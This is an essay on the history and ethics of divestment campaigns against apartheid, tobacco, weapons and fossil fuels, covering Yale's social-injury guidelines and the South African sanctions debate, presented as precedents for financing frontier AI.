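# Divestment campaigns against apartheid, tobacco, arms and fossil fuels as precedents for the ethics of financing AI

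## What divestment is and how the four campaigns ran

Divestment here means selling a company's shares or bonds for ethical or political reasons. Since the 1960s, campaigners have pressed universities, churches, pension funds and city governments to divest over apartheid (South Africa's system of white rule and legal segregation), tobacco, certain weapons and fossil fuels. These four campaigns are the obvious precedents for the newer question of whether investors should divest from frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models.

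### Divestment and its neighbours

People often confuse divestment with other kinds of economic pressure. The American movement against apartheid used most of these at once, so it is a convenient example for telling them apart.

A university divested when it sold its General Motors shares because the company built cars in South Africa. *Disinvestment* was a company's own withdrawal from the country, as when General Motors gave up its South African subsidiary. The movement sought divestment in order to bring about disinvestment, according to *Documenting the U.S. Solidarity Movement* (Knight, 2004). Knight worked from 1975 to 2001 at the American Committee on Africa, one of the campaign's main organisers.

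Exclusion is a standing rule against holding certain companies, so a fund that owns no tobacco shares can still exclude tobacco, even though it has none to divest. A Massachusetts law of the mid-1990s did both by requiring complete divestment from tobacco and barring future holdings.

Engagement means staying invested and using votes, shareholder resolutions and talks to change what a company does. Some American churches did this over South Africa, keeping their stock and filing resolutions (Davis, 1993, *Squeezing Apartheid*). Engagement competes with divestment because an investor who has sold has no vote left. For this reason, *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign* (Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury, 2013) advises investors to try talks first. It also warns that whoever buys the shares may care less about the issue than the seller did.

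In a boycott, customers refuse to buy a product, which directly cuts the company's sales. Opponents of apartheid boycotted Outspan oranges, Shell petrol and the Krugerrand, a South African gold coin. Many American cities ran what amounted to a boycott of their own by giving preference to suppliers that did no business in South Africa when they bought goods and services.

State sanctions are legal prohibitions that bind even people who disagree with them. The Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act, which the US Congress passed in 1986, banned new American investment in South Africa, new bank loans, sales to the police and military, and imports of South African coal, steel, uranium and farm goods. A university that divests sells only its own holdings, which anyone else can still buy.

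### Who receives the money

That last point depends on the difference between the primary and secondary markets. In the primary market, a company sells new shares or bonds and receives the proceeds. In the secondary market, investors trade existing shares and bonds among themselves.

Suppose a university buys 1,000 new shares from a company at $10 each, so the company receives $10,000. Two years later the university decides that the company's business is wrong and sells the shares to a hedge fund for $12,000. That money goes to the university, and the company's finances don't change. If the university had refused to buy the new shares in the first place, the company would have had to find another buyer or raise $10,000 less. Loans are like new shares in this respect, because a bank that declines to renew a loan withholds money from the borrower itself.

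Most divestment takes place in the secondary market. A sale there can still affect the company indirectly, because if enough investors sell, the share price falls and the company raises less money from its next issue of shares. *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, 1999) found little discernible effect of this kind in the case of South Africa. NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?* (2015), an excerpt from a New Yorker article, gives the usual explanation that if a university sells a $10 share for $9, an investor without its scruples will buy it and resell it at $10.

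Campaigners have offered four main reasons to divest anyway. The taint argument is that holding the shares associates the investor with a wrong, whether or not selling them would change anything. The benefit argument is that investors should not profit from wrongs done to others. The leverage argument is that withholding capital will change what the company can or will do. The stigma argument is that public divestment marks an industry as disreputable, which makes political or legal action against it more likely.

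The hedge fund in the example matters a great deal to the leverage argument but hardly at all to the others. An investor worried about taint or ill-gotten profit resolves that worry by selling, no matter who buys. An investor who hopes to stigmatise an industry needs to publicise the sale.

### Apartheid

The American campaign started by targeting banks. In 1966 the American Committee on Africa and the University Christian Movement organised a protest against a $40 million credit that ten US banks had extended to the South African government. Churches and community groups joined, and supporters withdrew about $23 million from the banks. The credit ended in 1969. In 1973 the committee and the churches campaigned against $70 million in loans that forty banks, 11 of them American, had made to the same government through the European-American Banking Corporation. Another bank campaign followed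 in 1977, after American bank lending to South Africa had risen from just under $1 billion in 1974 to $1.8 billion in 1975.

Students joined the campaign against apartheid in large numbers after the Soweto uprising of 1976. They occupied administrative offices, built replicas of squatters' shanties on campus lawns, and demanded that colleges sell their holdings in every company with operations in South Africa or loans to it. Many companies responded by signing the Sullivan Principles, a code of employment practice drafted by Leon Sullivan, a minister who sat on the board of General Motors. The code had 12 signatories at first and 127 by June 1987, and trustees who did not want to divest could cite it in their defense. The movement rejected the code because a company could sign it and still sell fuel, vehicles or computers to the South African police and military, as several signatories did.

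By 1982 more than 30 colleges and universities had withdrawn over $100 million, by Davis's count. The big numbers came later, when resistance inside South Africa and the government's repression of it were on the news. Knight counts 53 colleges that had divested at least in part before April 1985, 128 by February 1987 and 155 by August 1988. States and cities moved too: 28 states, 24 counties and 92 cities had adopted some form of sanction by 1991. (Davis has one more county and one fewer city. Both writers were campaigners, and their figures are better evidence of how far the movement spread than of what it achieved.)

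President P. W. Botha declared a state of emergency on 20 July 1985. Later that month Chase Manhattan told its South African customers that it would not renew their loans. Other banks followed, and in the resulting financial crisis the government suspended repayment of foreign debt on 1 September. A year later the US Congress passed the Anti-Apartheid Act over President Reagan's veto. By the end of 1987 more than 200 American companies had formally left, but South Africans could still buy General Motors cars built under licence and IBM computers from a local distributor. Because of such arrangements, five national organisations toughened their demand in January 1987, calling on companies that withdrew to end their licensing and franchising agreements as well. In September 1993, with a transition agreed, Nelson Mandela asked the world to lift economic sanctions. South Africa held its first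 democratic election the following April.

It is unclear how much money left South Africa. Knight's yearly figures for net capital outflow add up to 23.9 billion rand for 1985 to 1988. Ansar and colleagues, who cite Knight, give 2.3 billion for 1985 to 1989, which looks like a misplaced decimal point. Neither number measures divestment, because the outflow includes loans that banks called in and money that nervous owners moved abroad. Ansar and colleagues also class most of the money that the campaign caused to move as disinvestment by companies.

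### Tobacco

Health organisations were the first to divest from tobacco. In the 1980s the American Public Health Association, the American Cancer Society and the World Health Organization sold their tobacco holdings because profiting from smoking conflicted with their work against it. In May 1990 Harvard's president, Derek Bok, announced that the university had sold nearly $58 million of tobacco investments, citing the dangers of smoking and the companies' marketing to teenagers and in poor countries. Large public pension funds followed in the mid-1990s, as American regulators moved against the industry and states began to sue it for the cost of treating smokers.

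Ansar and colleagues see a pattern here that also fits South Africa: bodies with a special moral or professional stake divest first, then prominent universities and cities, then large pension funds and investors abroad. The pattern describes these two cases reasonably well, but there are very few examples to support it as a general law of divestment campaigns.

The demand had changed since the anti-apartheid movement, which a carmaker could satisfy by leaving South Africa while still making cars. A cigarette company could have met part of Bok's complaint by ending its advertising to teenagers, but to meet the rest it would have had to stop selling cigarettes.

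The tobacco campaign was financially small. Over three decades, about 80 of the roughly 1,000 funds and organisations that might have divested substantially from tobacco shares did so, selling about $5 billion worth in all. The big tobacco companies had a combined market value of about $500 billion in 2013.

### Controversial weapons

Some investors had avoided arms makers since at least the 1970s. The campaigns of the 1990s were narrower, targeting weapons that campaigners considered indiscriminate or inhumane whoever used them. They began with anti-personnel landmines, which keep maiming civilians long after a war ends. A group of non-governmental organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and governments agreed a treaty banning the weapon in 1997. A similar campaign against cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area, led to a treaty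 in 2008. *Financing Our Final Hour* (Kemp, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) reports that investor campaigns worked closely with both diplomatic efforts. Campaigners asked banks and pension funds to stop financing the producers, and a manufacturer could generally satisfy them by dropping the product.

Campaigners next targeted nuclear weapons. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons and the Dutch peace organisation PAX ran a campaign called Don't Bank on the Bomb, which has published annual reports since 2013 on the companies that make nuclear weapons and the institutions that finance them. The list of targets is short because fewer than 30 private companies maintain and develop these arsenals. Investors disagree about whether to exclude these companies, and a fund that excludes makers of cluster munitions may well hold makers of nuclear missiles.

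Nobody seems to have a good total for the money involved in the arms campaign. Ansar and colleagues looked for one and left the entry blank. PAX has since turned to autonomous weapons, and asks technology companies to promise not to contribute to them.

### Fossil fuels

The fossil fuel campaign began at Swarthmore, a small college near Philadelphia. Students there had travelled to West Virginia and seen mountaintop removal, in which mining companies blast away a summit to reach the coal beneath. A group called Mountain Justice grew out of those trips in October 2010 (*Swarthmore Mountain Justice forms*, 2022). In 2011 the group asked the college to sell its shares in the "sordid sixteen", sixteen American coal, oil and gas companies whose records on human rights and the environment the students considered appalling.

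Swarthmore had divested over apartheid after an eleven-year campaign by students and faculty, and in 1991 its board resolved that financial return alone would guide the college's investments from then on, according to *History*, an account by faculty who favour divestment. The later fossil fuel campaign conflicted with that rule. In 2013 the college estimated that divesting would cost $200 million over ten years, and in September the board refused to divest.

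According to the *Divestment Timeline* on a Swarthmore student site, 37 students and six alumni began a sit-in at the college's finance and investments office on 19 March 2015. It lasted 32 days, and more than 200 people took part. Meanwhile, the faculty passed a resolution proposing, as a compromise, that the college sell fossil fuel shares only where a manager ran a separate account for it, and leave its investments in pooled funds unchanged. The sit-in ended with a promise that the board would discuss divestment in May, though college officials told WHYY, in *Swarthmore students end month-long sit-in for fossil fuel divestment*, that the item had been on the agenda before the sit-in began. On 2 May the board declined to divest any of its $1.9 billion endowment, as Common Dreams (2015) reported. Students voted for partial divestment in 2017, and the board refused again.

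The campaign did much better elsewhere. In July 2012 the writer Bill McKibben, founder of the climate group 350.org, argued in Rolling Stone that, to keep an 80% chance of holding warming below 2°C, the world could emit only 565 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050. Burning the coal, oil and gas that companies already counted as reserves would release 2,795 billion. If these figures were right, the companies' business plans were the problem, and running mines more responsibly would not solve it. 350.org asked institutions to freeze new fossil fuel investment immediately and to sell what they held within five years. It also wanted companies to leave reserves in the ground and governments to pass laws such as a carbon tax. McKibben told WHYY, in *Students waiting for change where the divestment movement was born*, that nobody thought a college could bankrupt Exxon by selling its shares,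 and that the point was "politically bankrupting them".

A speaking tour in November 2012 took the idea of fossil fuel divestment across the United States, and by the spring of 2015 the campaign had reached over 400 campuses there, according to Common Dreams' *Growing Fossil Fuel Divestment Protests Hit Colleges Nationwide* (2015). By 2022, Kemp and colleagues report, 1,508 institutions worth $40.43 trillion had pledged to divest. That sum is the institutions' total wealth, of which fossil fuel shares were a small part (2 to 3% for American university endowments in 2013), and some of the pledges cover only coal.

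### Where frontier AI differs

Campaigners in all four cases could point to harm already done. South Africa's pass laws were in force, smokers were dying of lung cancer, children had stepped on mines, and the Swarthmore students had seen the flattened mountains. Fossil fuels and nuclear weapons are the closest precedents for AI, because much of the damage that campaigners feared from them lay in the future. But the planet had measurably warmed by 2011, and two cities had been attacked with nuclear weapons. The gravest harm that critics fear from frontier AI, a catastrophe that kills much or all of humanity, has not occurred even in part.

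By 1990 scientists no longer seriously disputed the link between smoking and cancer, but informed people still disagree about how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe. Among those who study and build these systems, some think the chance is high enough to outweigh every other consideration, and others think it is negligible. Kemp and colleagues, who name advanced AI as a possible next target for investor campaigns, write about global risks in general that the likelihood of many is "highly uncertain and potentially very low".

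## When an institution must act: the social-injury standard and the Kew Gardens principle

A university or pension fund that owns shares in a company needs a reason to treat the harm that company does as its own concern. *The Ethical Investor* (1972), by John Simon, Charles Powers and Jon Gunnemann, gives an influential answer. The book grew out of a Yale seminar on the university's investments. According to Yale's *Ethical Investing Policy*, the Yale Corporation, which governs the university, adopted the book's guidelines in April 1972, a month after publication, and several other universities later modelled their policies on the book. The University of Toronto's *Social and Political Issues With Respect to University Investment* (1994) also adopted its central concept.

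### The moral minimum

Simon, Powers and Gunnemann distinguish negative injunctions, or duties not to harm people, from affirmative duties to do them good. According to The New Journal, a magazine at Yale, they hold that the negative injunction against social injury applies to individuals and institutions alike, and they call it the "moral minimum".

The minimum requires a company to correct harm as well as avoid it, but only harm that the company itself causes. Mundheim's *The University as a Shareholder and Investor in Publicly Held Corporations*, a review of the book, gives the example of a company that expands a plant. The company may have to reduce the disruption that the expansion causes in the area, but it has no duty to fix problems that the area would have had anyway.

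People who think a company exists only to make profits often object that companies are bad at promoting the general welfare. Peat (1973) observed in *The University Portfolio and Social Responsibility* that this may be true and still have no bearing on the more modest duty to stop causing harm.

Much then depends on what counts as harm. *The Ethical Investor* defines social injury as the "injurious impact" that a company's activities turn out to have on anyone, including its employees and consumers. This especially includes activities that violate, or frustrate the enforcement of, domestic or international laws that protect people's health, safety or basic freedoms. Under this definition, a company does not cause social injury merely by doing business with another company that does.

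The word "particularly" leaves room for injuries that no law forbids. In the book's first hypothetical case, a company discharges industrial waste into waterways. The company appears to comply with the law, but the law is inadequate, and the book concludes that the discharge is a social injury. In another case, it allows that an inflationary price rise can be one too. Mundheim wonders whether a cosmetics company would then be guilty of diverting resources from necessities to frivolities.

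*The Ethical Investor* proposes that a university decide what counts as a social injury by consulting the opinions that substantial numbers of people there appear to hold. If those opinions are hard to make out, the university makes no finding, as in the book's hypothetical case of a company that supplies computers for missile-launching equipment in Egypt. This keeps the standard workable, but it means the same conduct can be an injury at one university and not at another. It also means a grave harm may never count as an injury if enough people dispute it, which matters for AI.

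### The Kew Gardens principle

A shareholder in a company that pollutes a river doesn't itself pollute the river, at least not in the ordinary sense, so a duty not to cause harm doesn't obviously apply to it. Simon, Powers and Gunnemann address this with a principle about bystanders, which they named after Kew Gardens, the part of Queens, New York, where a man murdered Kitty Genovese on 13 March 1964. According to the opening line of the New York Times report, quoted in IntroPsych's *Bystander Apathy*, 38 "respectable, law-abiding citizens" watched for more than half an hour while he stalked and stabbed her.

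According to the principle, a person who did not cause a harm may still have a duty to help, depending on four conditions:

- **Need.** Someone is suffering or about to suffer serious harm. The worse the harm, the stronger the duty.
- **Proximity.** The person is close enough to know about it. Closeness can be physical, like a neighbour's, but it can also come from a role or relationship that makes it the person's business to know.
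- **Capability.** There is something the person can reasonably do. A neighbour need not fight a man with a knife, but can telephone the police.
- **Last resort.** Nobody else is likely to help. This is hard to judge in a crowd, because each person can assume that another has already called.

A shareholder meets the conditions of the Kew Gardens principle when a company is doing serious harm, the shareholder knows about the harm and has a vote that might help, and neither the managers nor anyone else is correcting it.

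The story behind the Kew Gardens principle's name was wrong in important respects. According to SafeGrowth's *Reversing the by-stander effect* (2016), a post on a crime-prevention blog, journalists later found that one witness had called the police and another had shouted at the attacker. In *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping* (2007), Manning, Levine and Collins argue that the evidence does not support the tale of 38 inactive witnesses. They call the tale a modern parable, the opposite of the good Samaritan, and attribute its power to its moral about the dangers of groups.

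The principle still holds after the correction, because it concerns what a neighbour ought to do, not how many failed to do it. A neighbour who called the police did what the principle requires, while one who heard a noise and took it for a quarrel did not know of the need, and so did not meet the condition of proximity. The correction does weaken the story as evidence that bystanders generally do nothing, and so as a reason not to assume that somebody else will act. It also takes away some of the principle's emotional force, which came from the picture of 38 people at their windows.

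The principle is harder to defend when it is extended from neighbours to shareholders. Peat thought the book's reliance on a metaphor here was one of its major weaknesses, given its rigour elsewhere. He thought it passed too lightly over whether a shareholder has any causal connection with the injury, and ignored the difference between buying new shares and trading existing ones. He reduced the principle to a duty to do whatever one can when nobody else will act, "no matter how futile the effort may appear".

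That last phrase is unfair, since the condition of capability excuses people who can do nothing useful. But Peat's main complaint is good. One telephone call might save a life, whereas a university with a thousandth of a company's votes can rarely determine the outcome by itself. The university is, however, a part owner. It chose to hold the shares, receives the dividends and has a right to vote, which connects it more closely with the company's conduct than a stranger at a window is connected with a murder. This seems enough to support a duty to vote against the injury, because voting takes so little effort, but it is less clear that it supports a duty to sell.

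### From finding to sale

Under the guidelines, a university normally looks into possible wrongdoing only after another shareholder proposes a resolution or a member of the university raises a concern. A council of twelve then investigates: three professors, three students, three alumni, a trustee, an administrator and another employee. The trustees make the final decision, but they must presume that the council's recommendation is right unless they have reason to depart from it.

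Yale's version of the council is the Advisory Committee on Investor Responsibility, whose eight members advise a committee of the Yale Corporation. The members do not see which securities the university owns (Yale Daily News, 2022), so they have to judge a company's conduct without knowing how much money Yale has in it.

Suppose the council finds that a company's waste is making people ill. The university will vote for a resolution to reduce the injury, unless the proposed means are ineffective or unreasonable. It will take formal action of its own only if the injury is grave and no other shareholder has taken effective steps. The guidelines, which Yale's *Ethical Investing Policy* reproduces, also tell the university to hold back in certain circumstances:

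- If cleaning up would put the company at a serious disadvantage against equally dirty rivals, the university first has to establish whether anyone can persuade management to bring about a correction across the industry.
- If only government can reasonably solve the problem, the university confines itself to urging management to seek government action.
- If, in extraordinary circumstances, acting would impair the university's educational work, for example by dividing it deeply, the university does not act.

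Selling is the last step. The university sells if the injury is grave and its votes, combined with others' efforts, are unlikely to end the grave part of the injury within a reasonable time. It need not lose a series of votes first. Mundheim also quotes a provision for selling on financial grounds, when correcting the injury would significantly impair the return.

Yale has since made the test stricter. In 1989 the Corporation's committee limited shareholder action to "substantial social injury" that the university can competently evaluate under criteria reflecting a broad moral consensus. In 2013 it added that Yale should not support a resolution against an activity that complies with the letter and intent of a law balancing competing political interests in a democracy. The 2013 rule is hard to reconcile with the book's first hypothetical case, in which a polluter obeyed the law but caused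 social injury.

### Yale and Sudan

In 2006 Yale applied the procedure to oil companies in Sudan. The Sudanese government and its militias had been committing atrocities in Darfur since 2003, and the US government had determined that genocide had occurred. Sudan's government relied heavily on oil revenue. With research help from a human rights clinic at Yale Law School, the advisory committee concluded that the companies were supplying the means of genocide, a grave social injury. It recommended divesting from them and from Sudanese government bonds. In February the Corporation voted unanimously to restrict investment in certain oil and gas companies.

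Yale's president, Richard Levin, named seven companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, and said they provided "the lion's share" of the revenue, the Associated Press reported. Yale held stock in only one of them, a holding Levin called "a small piece of a large fund", so in practice the decision was much more an exclusion than a divestment. A member of the law school's clinic told Yale Daily News that he expected it to matter mainly for future holdings.

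Yale "presumed" that the companies were committing grave social injury because they were a source of the government's revenue, according to its statement in The Harvard Crimson's *Yale Drops Sinopec as Harvard Holds*. A company could therefore be listed without taking part in an atrocity or intending one. The rule that doing business with an injurious *company* is no injury did not protect these companies, because they were paying a government. Yale's own account of the case describes research and a recommendation but no attempt to talk to the companies. The guidelines allow divestment without talks where talks and votes look hopeless, as they probably did here.

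Yale was more cautious about apartheid and tobacco. It talked to the American companies in its portfolio that operated in South Africa, and between 1978 and 1994 it sold its shares in 17 whose conduct remained incompatible with its policy, worth about $23 million. Its advisory committee found possible social injury in the marketing and distribution of cigarettes but not in their manufacture. Yale therefore kept the option of holding tobacco shares, which Harvard had sold, and supported shareholder resolutions on health warnings and advertising to minors. Yale's distinction makes sense if adults who know the risks are entitled to smoke, but it will seem evasive to someone who thinks the product itself is the injury.

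The finding on arms also depended on judgement. Since 2018 Yale has barred investment in retailers that sell assault weapons to the public, but in 2024 its advisers concluded that making military weapons for authorised sales was not a grave social injury, according to Yale Daily News' *Yale refuses to divest from military weapons manufacturers amid student protests* (2024). The university said such weapons support "socially necessary uses", including national security (Yale Daily News, 2024). The definition of social injury does not mention useful purposes, so it gave Yale little help in weighing the benefits against the harm.

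### Neutrality, academic freedom and competence

Many academics think a university should take no position on such questions, because its members need to be free to disagree and an official view puts pressure on anyone who rejects it. Reaching that view can also encourage slogans and split the university into camps. Opponents of divestment from Israel at Brown University similarly warned in *The Case Against Divestment* that endorsing a polarising position would alienate members of the university and stifle dialogue.

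Simon, Powers and Gunnemann agree that a university should protect the conditions for academic work, and so should stay out of disputes such as whether to continue the war in Vietnam. But they argue that a shareholder cannot be neutral in the same way. Abstaining on a resolution often supports management in practice, and where a resolution needs a set percentage of all shares, abstaining amounts to voting against it. The best the university can do is treat the decision as non-academic business, like awarding a construction contract. For the same reason, they give the final decision to the trustees and have the trustees appoint the council, so that nobody mistakes it for an elected parliament of the university.

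The reply shows that owning shares involves choices, but not that those choices will leave academic life undisturbed. Mundheim pointed out that a council of professors and students will seem to speak for the university whatever its formal status, and that overruling it could provoke the confrontation the authors wanted to avoid. The definition of social injury makes this problem worse because it relies partly on opinion within the university. If the standard came entirely from outside, say from law, the trustees could say they were only enforcing it. Mundheim preferred a temporary committee of trustees. He also wanted universities to press for more varied boards of directors, which they could do without taking sides on particular issues.

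One objection is that trustees and students know little about mining or missile components and may do damage by meddling. The authors answer that the council investigates each case, builds up precedents as common-law courts do, and ordinarily leaves the initiative to others. They expect the administrative cost to be small. Peat thought they had said too little about the time and money that fact-finding takes, and Mundheim thought they had underestimated the cost to universities in general. Mundheim added that their cost-benefit analysis decided very little, because nobody can measure the benefits of a university's vote or compare them with its costs. The result therefore depends on who has the burden of proof, and the authors had placed it on those who oppose acting.

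The objection also has a democratic version, which is that a minority of shareholders shouldn't decide what society needs when voters can elect a government to regulate companies. Mundheim found this partly persuasive but sided with the authors, because he thought regulation was too rigid and too exposed to business pressure to deal with every problem. Brandeis University reached a similar compromise in its policy, which holds that judging companies is not one of a university's primary missions, but that a university should still use what power it has as an investor to prevent or correct social injury.

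### Purity and effectiveness

Peat reports that *The Ethical Investor* assumes from the outset that no portfolio can be "clean" in a complex industrial society. The book discusses twelve things a shareholder can do and ranks them roughly by aggressiveness. Declining to buy a stock is the least aggressive, and divestment is hardly more so. Litigation ranks near the top, below public statements that accompany other shareholder action. The book rules out buying shares in order to campaign, because that would turn a duty to correct harm into a mission to do good.

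*The Ethical Investor* favors engagement over divestment. It compares divestment to a soldier in a war film who has run out of ammunition and "finally hurls his rifle at the advancing hordes", which "may help slightly". On this view, the university should sell its shares only when the harm is grave and neither the university nor anyone else can do anything about it in the near future.

By that stage, however, the Kew Gardens principle gives little reason to sell. The duty to act depended on being able to help, and the university sells because it has concluded that it can't help as a shareholder. *The Ethical Investor* says that the university should then "disaffiliate", which sounds more like the taint argument than a duty to help.

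## Calls for sanctions from black South Africans as a warrant for divestment

From at least 1959, black South African leaders asked foreign opponents of apartheid to apply economic pressure. This put those opponents in an easier position than the neighbour in the Kew Gardens principle, who has to judge for himself whether someone needs help and what would help. But other South Africans who opposed apartheid asked foreigners to keep trading and investing, and opinion surveys seemed to support both sides.

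### The appeals

Albert Luthuli (also spelled Lutuli) was president of the African National Congress (ANC), the main organisation of black resistance to white rule. In December 1959 he and the leaders of the South African Indian Congress and the Liberal Party asked the British public to boycott South African produce for one month. *Joint Statement by Chief Albert Lutuli, Dr. G.M. Naicker and Peter Brown* (1959) explained that petitions and passive resistance had failed, that strikes were illegal, and that non-white people had too little buying power for their own boycotts to work well. The three leaders turned to Britain in particular because its Parliament had approved the Act of Union, which created the South African state.

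In their *Appeal from Chief Luthuli* (1960), Luthuli, Naicker and Brown expected the objection that non-white people would suffer first. "This may be so," they answered, but "every organisation which commands any important Non-White support" favoured boycotts, and the alternative was unending discrimination. British campaigners publicised the appeal to answer people who made that objection, such as the writer of a letter to a north London newspaper, according to the Anti-Apartheid Movement Archives. The appeal requested a one-month boycott, but the movement based its boycott campaigns on it for the next 35 years, according to the archive's note on the appeal.

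Later appeals asked for more. In *Joint statement*, Luthuli and Martin Luther King Jr. called on people to press their governments for economic sanctions, to refuse South African goods, and not to "trade or invest in South Africa" (Lutuli and King, 1962). The American Committee on Africa organised the appeal and gathered over a hundred sponsors from around the world. In *To Bertrand Russell*, King and Lutuli (1962) invited the philosopher to be a sponsor. The appeal left open whether an American who owned shares in General Motors was investing in South Africa.

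By the 1980s trade unions also supported disinvestment. In June 1984 FOSATU, a federation of mostly black unions, said that it was concerned about members' jobs but that calls for disinvestment were doing some good and should continue, according to the Workers and Socialist Party's *Sanctions and Disinvestment*. COSATU, a larger federation, launched at the end of 1985 with 33 unions and 449,679 paid-up members, according to *COSATU Launch*. COSATU's president, Elijah Barayi, told a rally that it was "fully in favor of disinvestment" if the government would not end apartheid. The Los Angeles Times' *Black Labor Federation in South Africa ‘Fully in Favor’ of Divestiture* reports that he believed black people would suffer no more than they already did.

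*What will Kennedy say now?* is a good guide to where South African groups and leaders stood on sanctions in the late 1980s, although it appeared in 1988 in the magazine of Inkatha, a mainly Zulu movement that opposed sanctions. It summarises a review by the Investor Responsibility Research Center, a non-profit group in Washington whose earlier research had helped the American divestment campaign. The ANC and several of its rivals backed sanctions unconditionally. The Catholic bishops wanted limited measures, such as an airline ban, that would not destroy the economy. Desmond Tutu, the Anglican archbishop of Cape Town, sometimes called for sanctions aimed at freeing political prisoners and opening negotiations, and sometimes for a symbolic break in diplomatic relations. COSATU was having second thoughts about disinvestment. Many of its members would have liked one decisive blow, but foreign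 governments and companies had acted piecemeal, which "hurts their members' interests but does not visibly affect the white establishment".

### The case against sanctions

Mangosuthu Buthelezi led Inkatha and headed the government of KwaZulu, one of the "homelands" the state had set aside for black people. He opposed sanctions on moral and practical grounds. Inkatha's magazine, Clarion Call (1988), argued that black workers "vote with their feet" when they queue for jobs outside foreign-owned factories, and that no such factory stood idle for lack of black people willing to work in it.

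A worker's decision to take a job is poor evidence that he opposes sanctions. If he has a family to feed, he will take the job even if he hopes sanctions succeed, since turning it down would cost him his wages and do nothing to the government. But the worry that sanctions would cause hunger was real, and many supporters of sanctions shared it.

Helen Suzman, a white member of parliament and for many years its most persistent critic of apartheid, also opposed sanctions, as did her Progressive Federal Party. She thought economic growth was drawing black workers into skilled jobs and giving them bargaining power, which they would lose if the economy shrank. Luthuli had thought the pressure black people could exert inside the country was too weak, so the two disagreed about how change would come.

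### Two surveys and two headlines

Both sides wanted to show that ordinary black people agreed with them. The sociologist Lawrence Schlemmer surveyed 451 black production workers in the Transvaal and Port Elizabeth in 1984, and a separate team interviewed another 100 in Durban. Time reported that the US State Department paid for the study.

Schlemmer's *Overseas investment in SA* reports a survey in which interviewers described two men with opposing views. Samuel wanted foreigners to stop buying South African goods and building factories there, "so as to frighten the South African government into getting rid of Apartheid". Joseph wanted them to continue "because it makes jobs for all people in South Africa". Of the respondents, 75% agreed with Joseph. When asked more simply whether it was good or bad that groups abroad were discouraging investment, 74% said it was bad.

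Mark Orkin, of the Community Agency for Social Enquiry, surveyed urban black South Africans in 1985 and published the results in *Disinvestment, the struggle, and the future* (1986). He offered respondents a middle position and told them which political groups supported each view. The 1985 shares below come from the Mail & Guardian's *Blacks do back sanctions, warns survey* (1987).

| | Schlemmer, 1984 | Orkin, 1985 |
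|---|---|---|
| Respondents | Black production workers | Black city residents |
| Options | Disinvestment and boycott, or continued trade and investment | Full disinvestment, conditional disinvestment, or none |
| For disinvestment | 25% | About a quarter full, about half conditional |
| Against | 75% | About a quarter |

Based on Schlemmer's result, Time reported that the campaign "is opposed by those it is meant to help", while Orkin used his own result to claim that 73% of black people in the cities favoured some form of disinvestment.

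But about a quarter of respondents in each survey supported full disinvestment. The headline results differ mainly because of how the surveys treated people who wanted companies to stay only on certain conditions. In Schlemmer's survey, they had to choose between Samuel and Joseph, and might well have chosen Joseph. Orkin gave them a separate answer and counted it as support for disinvestment.

Schlemmer's third question did offer a compromise, but only on working conditions. In response, 59% said American companies should build as many factories as they could. Another 32% wanted them to operate only if they paid high wages and provided good pensions and help with housing, even if this meant fewer jobs, and 9% wanted them out. Schlemmer concluded that total disinvestment had virtually no support. One could equally say that 41% were willing to give up some jobs, either for better conditions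 or for withdrawal. None of his options allowed companies to stay on condition that the government changed its policies.

Each man's wording favoured the result he reported. Schlemmer thought his first question leaned towards Samuel because it mentioned getting rid of apartheid. But the question presents Joseph's jobs as a fact and the end of apartheid only as Samuel's hope. Orkin's 1987 survey, which used the same method, leaned the other way, because respondents who opposed sanctions had to choose an answer that the interviewer linked to President Botha and his government. Schlemmer objected that this mixed a question about sanctions with one about leaders, and said he was surprised that as many as 26% still chose it. Orkin replied that people needed the political background, which is a fair reason to supply it but doesn't remove the bias.

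Some of the difference may also reflect a real change in opinion. Unrest spread between the two surveys, and in 1985 a Gallup affiliate found that 77% of urban black people favoured sanctions, even at the cost of their own jobs. In the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Blacks Give U.S. Firms Low Mark on Apartheid* (1985), Schlemmer attributed the change to the unrest and to a growing belief that the hardship would be temporary. However, *Listening to the silent majority* reports that a May 1989 Gallup poll for the Chamber of Mines, which represented employers, found that 82% of black respondents opposed sanctions.

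Orkin's 1987 survey, which included rural areas, is probably the most informative. Two thirds of its 800 respondents supported sanctions. When interviewers then asked about job losses, 60% would accept none, 26% would accept some but not many, and 14% would support sanctions however many jobs were lost. So at least 27% of respondents supported sanctions but would accept no job losses from them. Most black South Africans seem to have wanted foreign pressure on the government without losing jobs over it.

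People abroad often left out these details. A memo for chapters of the AJC, an American Jewish organisation, stated that "74% of black South Africans opposed disinvestment", which matches Schlemmer's figure for production workers. The British minister Malcolm Rifkind was more careful in Parliament, where he attributed the 75% to black workers, called black opinion "sharply divided", and advised some caution about polls taken under South African conditions (Hansard, 1985).

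### What a victims' call can do

A request for sanctions from the people whom apartheid harmed could support an investor's decision to divest by expressing their consent to the hardship sanctions would cause, providing evidence that sanctions would help, or giving outsiders standing to get involved. The objection that nobody had authorised Luthuli or Tutu to speak for all black South Africans weakens the argument from consent much more than the other two.

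Luthuli could consent to hardship for himself, but not to the loss of a Port Elizabeth car worker's job. Schlemmer argued that campaigners should heed black workers' preferences because these workers were "the people on whose behalf the disinvestment campaign is waged abroad". Unions had a better claim to consent for workers than political leaders did, since people who join a union expect to bear some hardship from its decisions. But most black workers did not belong to COSATU's unions, and Schlemmer found that union members were no more likely than other workers to support disinvestment. Many of his respondents sympathised with the organisations campaigning for it, but people can follow a leader without agreeing to all his policies, especially one that may put them out of work.

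Even inside South Africa it was hard to tell what workers had agreed to, and a university trustee in Connecticut could hardly have settled the question. In March 1985 community organisations in Port Elizabeth called on people to stay away from work in protest at price rises and job losses, after a meeting of 4,000 had endorsed the plan. Several unions opposed it, saying they had consulted their members factory by factory. The community organisations said they too had visited the factories and found tremendous support. Work In Progress' *Eastern Cape Unions & Community Organisations in Conflict* (1985) reports that almost the entire African workforce stayed at home, and that the unions then said their members had done so out of fear.

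Read strictly, though, the objection requires a mandate that black South Africans could not give under apartheid. They had no vote in national elections, and the government had outlawed the ANC in 1960. If only an authorised representative could ask for help, a government could protect itself from foreign pressure by denying its victims representation. Black South Africans had not authorised foreign companies to invest in the country either, so the lack of a mandate is no reason to prefer continued investment. The lost jobs still count against sanctions, and they count for more when the people losing them have not agreed to the sanctions.

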